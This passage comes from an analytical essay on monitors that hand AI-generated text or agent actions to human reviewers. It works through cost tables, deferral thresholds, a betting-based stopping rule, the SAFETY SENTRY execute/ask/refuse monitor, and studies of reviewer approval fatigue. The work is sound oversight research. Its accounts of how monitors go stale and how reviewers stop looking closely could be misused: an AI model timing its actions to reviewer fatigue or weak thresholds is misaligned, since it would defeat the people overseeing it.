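A person taking over can also continue the text or start again, but starting again takes much more work. Halfway through the 200-token reply, finishing takes 104 units and rewriting the whole text takes 204, so rewriting is worthwhile only if the first half contains more than ten errors. Sometimes the person can't start again at all, for instance when the reader has already seen the first half. *Do Not Restart* (2026) covers the equivalent problem between models, such as a task where a payment has already gone through and the successor must finish without repeating or undoing it.

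Most of the extra expense of using the full record would not apply to a person who stays with the text, because they read the record only once. The strong model processes it again at every step, which made each step 1.6 to 2.2 times as expensive as with a summary.

Letters and summaries also have no clear division between the files and the record, because the text is most of the record. The nearest equivalent is the reasoning some models write before answering. By analogy with Ganz and colleagues' results, a tool might hide this reasoning from an expert and show it to someone who knows less than the model. This is speculative, because people may be better or worse than models at ignoring a bad argument.

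There is little direct evidence on people. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a two-part experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first part, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants extended that code without AI. Whether the first participants had used AI made no significant difference to how long the new participants took or to the quality of their code.

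This suggests that AI-assisted code is about as easy to continue as a colleague's. However, the features were finished, a developer had supervised the assistant, and the experiment took place in late 2024. Everyone in the second part took over somebody else's code, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the takeover itself.

*Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) tested shorter turns, with people and a model contributing to the same text. It timed people writing on phones, excluding the time the model took to generate text. They took an average of 146 seconds without a model, 189 seconds with a list of suggestions and 212 seconds when the model continued their text. They also wrote more with the model, about 340 characters instead of 260. The time per character was 0.56, 0.56 and 0.63 seconds, so the model didn't make writing faster. Reading and choosing probably took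 up the time people saved on typing.

Neither experiment varied how long the person kept control. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compares receiving models by giving each the same history at the same handover point. A test with people could likewise stop a letter at the same word for everyone, then ask some participants to write the next phrase, some the next sentence and some the rest of the letter.

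## How often to intervene

Most monitors have an adjustable threshold that determines how often they hand over to the person. More handovers correct more errors but take more of the person's time, so the designer has to choose a point on the deferral curve.

### Choosing a point on the curve

In the 200-token reply, a one-token handover carries a penalty of 5 (4 for the takeover and 1 for the token), and each error left carries a penalty of 10. Suppose a monitor has four possible settings.

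| Handovers | Errors left | Total at 5 per handover | Total at 1 per handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 5 | 70 | 54 |
| 8 | 2 | 60 | 28 |
| 16 | 1 | 90 | 26 |

With a penalty of 5 per handover, 8 handovers work best. If the penalty counts only the token and not the takeover, it falls to 1, and 16 handovers work slightly better.

The slope of the curve shows how many handovers are best for any level of effort per handover. The first 8 handovers remove 6 errors, so each saves 7.5 on average. The next 8 remove only one more error, so each saves 1.25 on average. Eight handovers are therefore best if the person's effort per handover, in the same units, is between 1.25 and 7.5, so a rough estimate of that effort is enough. If the effort is above 7.5, the monitor should make no handovers.

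The area under the curve can't determine how often to intervene, because it averages over settings that nobody would use. The model's accuracy without help is a poor guide too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent.

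### A budget or a price

Some teams set a limit on handovers, such as 8 per reply, instead of a price for each one. The best plan is then to hand over at the 8 places with the largest expected savings, which is equivalent to setting a cutoff that exactly 8 places exceed. The cutoff works as a price because the monitor hands over wherever the expected saving is above it. Economists call this a shadow price. In the table, a limit of 8 gives the same result as any price between 1.25 and 7.5.

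In practice, the monitor reaches the places in order, before the rest of the text has been written, so its cutoff has to be based on earlier texts. Suppose a letter begins with ten doubtful names and ends with the calculation of a payment. A monitor with a budget of 8 requests could use them all on the names and have none left for the calculation. Making a request whenever the expected benefit exceeds a fixed amount avoids this, but it doesn't limit the workload, and an unusually difficult letter could produce 40 requests.

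A monitor with one handover left, as in the earlier example, can do better by keeping it for later. Suppose the saving at each doubtful place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. At the last such place, the monitor should hand over whatever the saving is, which gives 5 on average. At the place before, it should hand over only if the saving is above 5, since waiting gives that much on average. The same backward calculation gives a cutoff of about 7.8 with five places still to come and 8.6 with ten.

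It also helps to share one budget of handovers across texts, since the limit is usually how much the person can do in a working day. If ten replies share 80 handovers, a difficult reply can use 15 and an easy reply only 1.

### A threshold between acting and asking

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a monitor whose threshold can move after training. It checks the actions of an agent that works with business software, such as a ticketing system or a password manager. Before each action, a model with 4 billion parameters gives a probability to each of three decisions, which are to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. If refusing is the most probable, the monitor refuses whatever the threshold. Otherwise it calculates

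q = probability of execute / (probability of execute + probability of ask)

and executes the action if q is at least as high as the threshold. For example, probabilities of 0.60 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing give a q of 0.67. The monitor executes the action at a threshold of 0.65 and asks at 0.68.

On 1,436 test actions with a threshold of 0.68, the monitor asked about 5.05 percent of the actions it should have executed, and executed 4.96 percent of those it should have asked about. None of the 18 general-purpose models tested did as well on both. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly in only 3.70 percent of cases, but it executed 57.79 percent of the actions that called for a question. Chen, Hu and Wang chose 0.68 using the test results, which could make the monitor look more accurate than it is, but the error rates were almost the same, at 4.63 and 5.12 percent, when they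 repeated the experiment with a threshold fixed beforehand. Two language models labelled the actions and the researchers settled disagreements, so the test doesn't show how real users would have answered.

The threshold of 0.68 minimises the sum of the two error rates. This is a sensible default, but it does not account for how common each kind of action is. About a third of the test actions called for a question, whereas only 4 percent of the tokens in the 200-token reply are wrong. With error rates of 5 percent in both directions, a monitor for that reply would catch 7.6 of the 8 errors on average and raise 9.6 false alarms. The total cost would be 17.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 90, compared with 80 for never intervening, so even a monitor this accurate would need a threshold that made it ask less often.

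The best threshold also varied between services. It was 0.38 for the ticketing system, 0.50 for a database and 0.78 for the password manager. All three minimise the same sum, which gives no extra weight to a leaked password. A company that considers a leak much worse than an unnecessary question should set the password manager's threshold even higher.

### A guarantee on false alarms

It is difficult to guarantee that false alarms will stay below a certain rate when a monitor checks constantly, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check of a faultless token had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 87 percent of faultless 200-token texts would have at least one.

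*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that write code. Its monitor can stop a run that seems likely to fail, but no person takes over. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

The monitor learns seven yes-or-no rules from completed runs, such as whether the agent has repeated failed actions at least 8 times in the last 50 steps. It fires at a step if any rule holds. It fires often even in good runs, so a single firing means little. From step 50 onwards, the share of steps on which it had fired never rose above 68 percent in about nine tenths of the successful training runs. In about four tenths of the failed runs, the share never fell below 88 percent. Chen and colleagues used the midpoint, 78 percent, as the reference rate.

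During a new run, the monitor in effect bets that the firing rate is above this reference. Its evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

e^(λX) / (1 − p + p × e^λ)

where X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, p is the reference rate of 0.78, and λ, the size of the bet, is about 0.33. A firing multiplies the evidence by about 1.065 and a quiet step by about 0.768, so one quiet step cancels roughly four firings. If the evidence reaches 100 at any point between steps 50 and 500, the monitor stops the run. This takes 73 firings in a row from the start.

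This limits false alarms because the bet is fair when the monitor fires at exactly the reference rate. The average multiplier is then 0.78 × 1.065 + 0.22 × 0.768, which is 1 apart from rounding. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however often they check their balance. The monitor can therefore check the evidence after every step without raising its false alarm rate above that limit.

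The monitor estimates the reference rate from past runs, so the theorem adds a term to the 1 percent limit to allow for error in that estimate. In one of the paper's illustrations this term is 2 percent, which makes the guaranteed limit 3 percent. The theorem assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that the monitor changes little when one training run is left out, but not that the runs are independent.

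In the experiment, the agent used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on 300 software problems, with 180 runs for training and 120 for testing. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 test runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, which reduced the number of solved problems to 19. Stopping these runs saved 34 percent of the tokens. The success rate was 21.6 percent among the runs that continued, compared with 18.3 percent when no runs were stopped.

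The measured false alarm rate was 13.6 percent, but it came from only 22 successful runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 percent. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at this scale because only 34 of the training runs were successful, which makes the learning term in the paper's simplified formula at least 36 percent at 95 percent confidence. A useful guarantee would need many more examples.

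The same betting rule could decide when a person should take over the rest of a text. It could act faster if the monitor rarely fired on good text. With a reference rate of 5 percent and a larger bet, a firing could multiply the evidence by 10 and a quiet step by 0.53, which is still a fair bet. Two firings in a row from the start would then be enough to trigger the handover. The rule is less suitable for correcting single tokens, because a wrong word is already in the text by the time the evidence has built up.

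### Learning to ask less often

A monitor could also ask often at first and less as it learns from the answers. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, analyse this for a system that answers a stream of questions from a fixed list of answers. For each question, the system can guess or ask an expert, and it gets no feedback on its guesses. In their tests, a correct guess scored +1, asking the expert scored −1 and a wrong guess scored −10.

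They measure regret against an ideal system that always knows the answer. Their most cautious method represents each question as a point in space, with similar questions close together. It guesses only if the new point lies inside the region enclosed by earlier questions that the expert answered the same way, and otherwise asks the expert. If each answer covers a region without dents or holes, the method is never wrong, and all its regret comes from asking.

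In the simplest case, each question is a point on a line. If the expert gave the same answer at positions 0.2 and 0.5, a question at 0.3 must have that answer too. With N possible answers and T questions, the expected number of requests to the expert is at most 2N × ln(T + 1). For 10 answers, this limit is about 138 requests in the first thousand questions and 276 in the first million. Réveillard and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

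Real questions need far more than one dimension. The programs that placed the questions in the tests used between 784 and 4,096. With that many, the enclosed regions stay almost empty unless the number of questions is enormous, so the cautious method would ask the expert nearly every time. To ask less often, Réveillard and colleagues propose a bolder version that guesses when a question is much closer to one region than to any other. A threshold sets how much closer it must be. In a test on Quora questions with 1,103 possible answers, where the dataset's labels took the expert's place, the bolder version had the lowest regret of the four methods compared, but its regret has no proven limit.

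Text generation is harder partly because a language model's next prefix contains whatever it has just written, while the theory assumes that each question arrives independently of what the system did before. The result depends on that assumption. If an opponent could choose the questions, they could always pick one near the boundary between two answers, and the regret would grow in proportion to the number of questions. A language model's prefixes are neither independent nor chosen by an opponent.

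In the classification problem, a correct answer also applies to every later question in the same region. This doesn't hold for text, where the right word after one prefix may be wrong after a similar one, and several words may be right. Both settings share the problem of missing feedback, because a monitor that learns only from handovers gets no information about the errors it let through.

### How frequent requests affect the answers

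So far, we have assumed that the person's answers are equally good however many requests they receive. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience.

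| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The submissions didn't get shorter, and reviewers in the same projects didn't become more lenient towards code written by people. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers had got used to approving and looked less closely.

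Better code is also a plausible explanation, because the agents received updates during the period and the study did not measure their quality. The fall in comments doesn't rule this out, since reviewers have less to comment on when code is good. The study followed each reviewer over time but did not control the number of requests, so it can't show what would happen if that number doubled.

Other evidence suggests that very frequent requests can lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and their files. In 80 of them, the user had switched off approval or let everything through, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. These are reports of problems, so they can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. According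 to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight, and Microsoft argues for sending people only the uncertain or higher-impact actions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue affects safety, using 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When the reviewer tired after 25 requests, the best policy sent 64 percent of the actions for review and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when every action was sent. When the reviewer tired after 50, the best policy sent 72 percent.

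Turan says that this follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about people. But the simulation shows how fatigue would affect the penalty for a handover. Suppose an extra request makes the person 2 percentage points less likely to correct each later error, and ten errors are still to come that day. The request then causes 0.2 missed errors on average, which raises its penalty from 5 to 7. In the first table, 8 handovers would still be the best choice, but only just.

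People can miss errors because errors are rare, but there is less evidence about this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects with no visible sign. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who trust a system too much stop forming their own view of the task and may eventually lose the skill to check it, but gives no measurements. No one seems to have varied how often people are asked to correct a model's text and counted the errors they miss.

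An overcautious monitor sends many requests, most of them false alarms, so the person tires and comes to expect nothing wrong. A selective monitor sends few requests, and most of them are warranted, so the person has good reason to take each one seriously. The greater danger with a selective monitor is probably that the person stops following the text between requests and needs longer to take over.

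A writing tool could look for signs of fading attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise when the work becomes more complex. The tool would have to measure time spent reading rather than time from submission to review, whose median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours in Yu and colleagues' data, probably because the code spent longer waiting.

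### When a threshold goes stale

A fixed threshold can stop working well over time. The break-even rule for the 200-token reply, to hand over when the chance of error is above 5/10, stays correct as long as the costs don't change. But a monitor usually compares a score with its threshold, and the chance of error at a given score can change. Replacing the model can change it, and so can raising or lowering the temperature, as the example of "all" showed.

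Chen, Hu and Wang tested their monitor on a new kind of work, using an email service that was absent from its training. At the same threshold of 0.68, unnecessary questions rose from 5.05 to 16.49 percent and missed questions from 4.96 to 7.69 percent. The monitor was still more accurate overall than the other models in that test, but a user would have had about three times as many needless interruptions.

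They also tested the monitor on four combinations of language model and agent software. Unnecessary questions ranged from 4.8 to 9.9 percent and missed questions from 5.5 to 14.7 percent. The combination that had produced the training data had the highest rate of missed questions, so using a familiar model does not guarantee a good threshold.

Changing the scoring model has a similar effect. In Turan's test, the threshold with the lowest cost, on a scale of 100, was 0 when Claude Haiku scored the actions and 10 when the stronger Claude Sonnet did. A threshold of 0 sends every action to the reviewer. The difference is small and comes from one set of 125 actions, but a team that upgraded the scorer and kept the old threshold would have asked for some unnecessary reviews.

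Statistical guarantees don't prevent this. The *Learn then Bet* theorem assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so its guarantee can fail with a new model or a new kind of text, and the monitor may not show the problem.

The number of handovers is easy to track, and a sudden change is a good reason to check the threshold. Missed errors can increase even when the number is steady, because the monitor may be flagging different tokens. To check for this, someone has to read text that the monitor let through. In the 200-token example, the best setting leaves 2 errors in each reply, so a reader should find about ten in five complete replies. If a later sample of five contains twenty, the threshold probably needs resetting.
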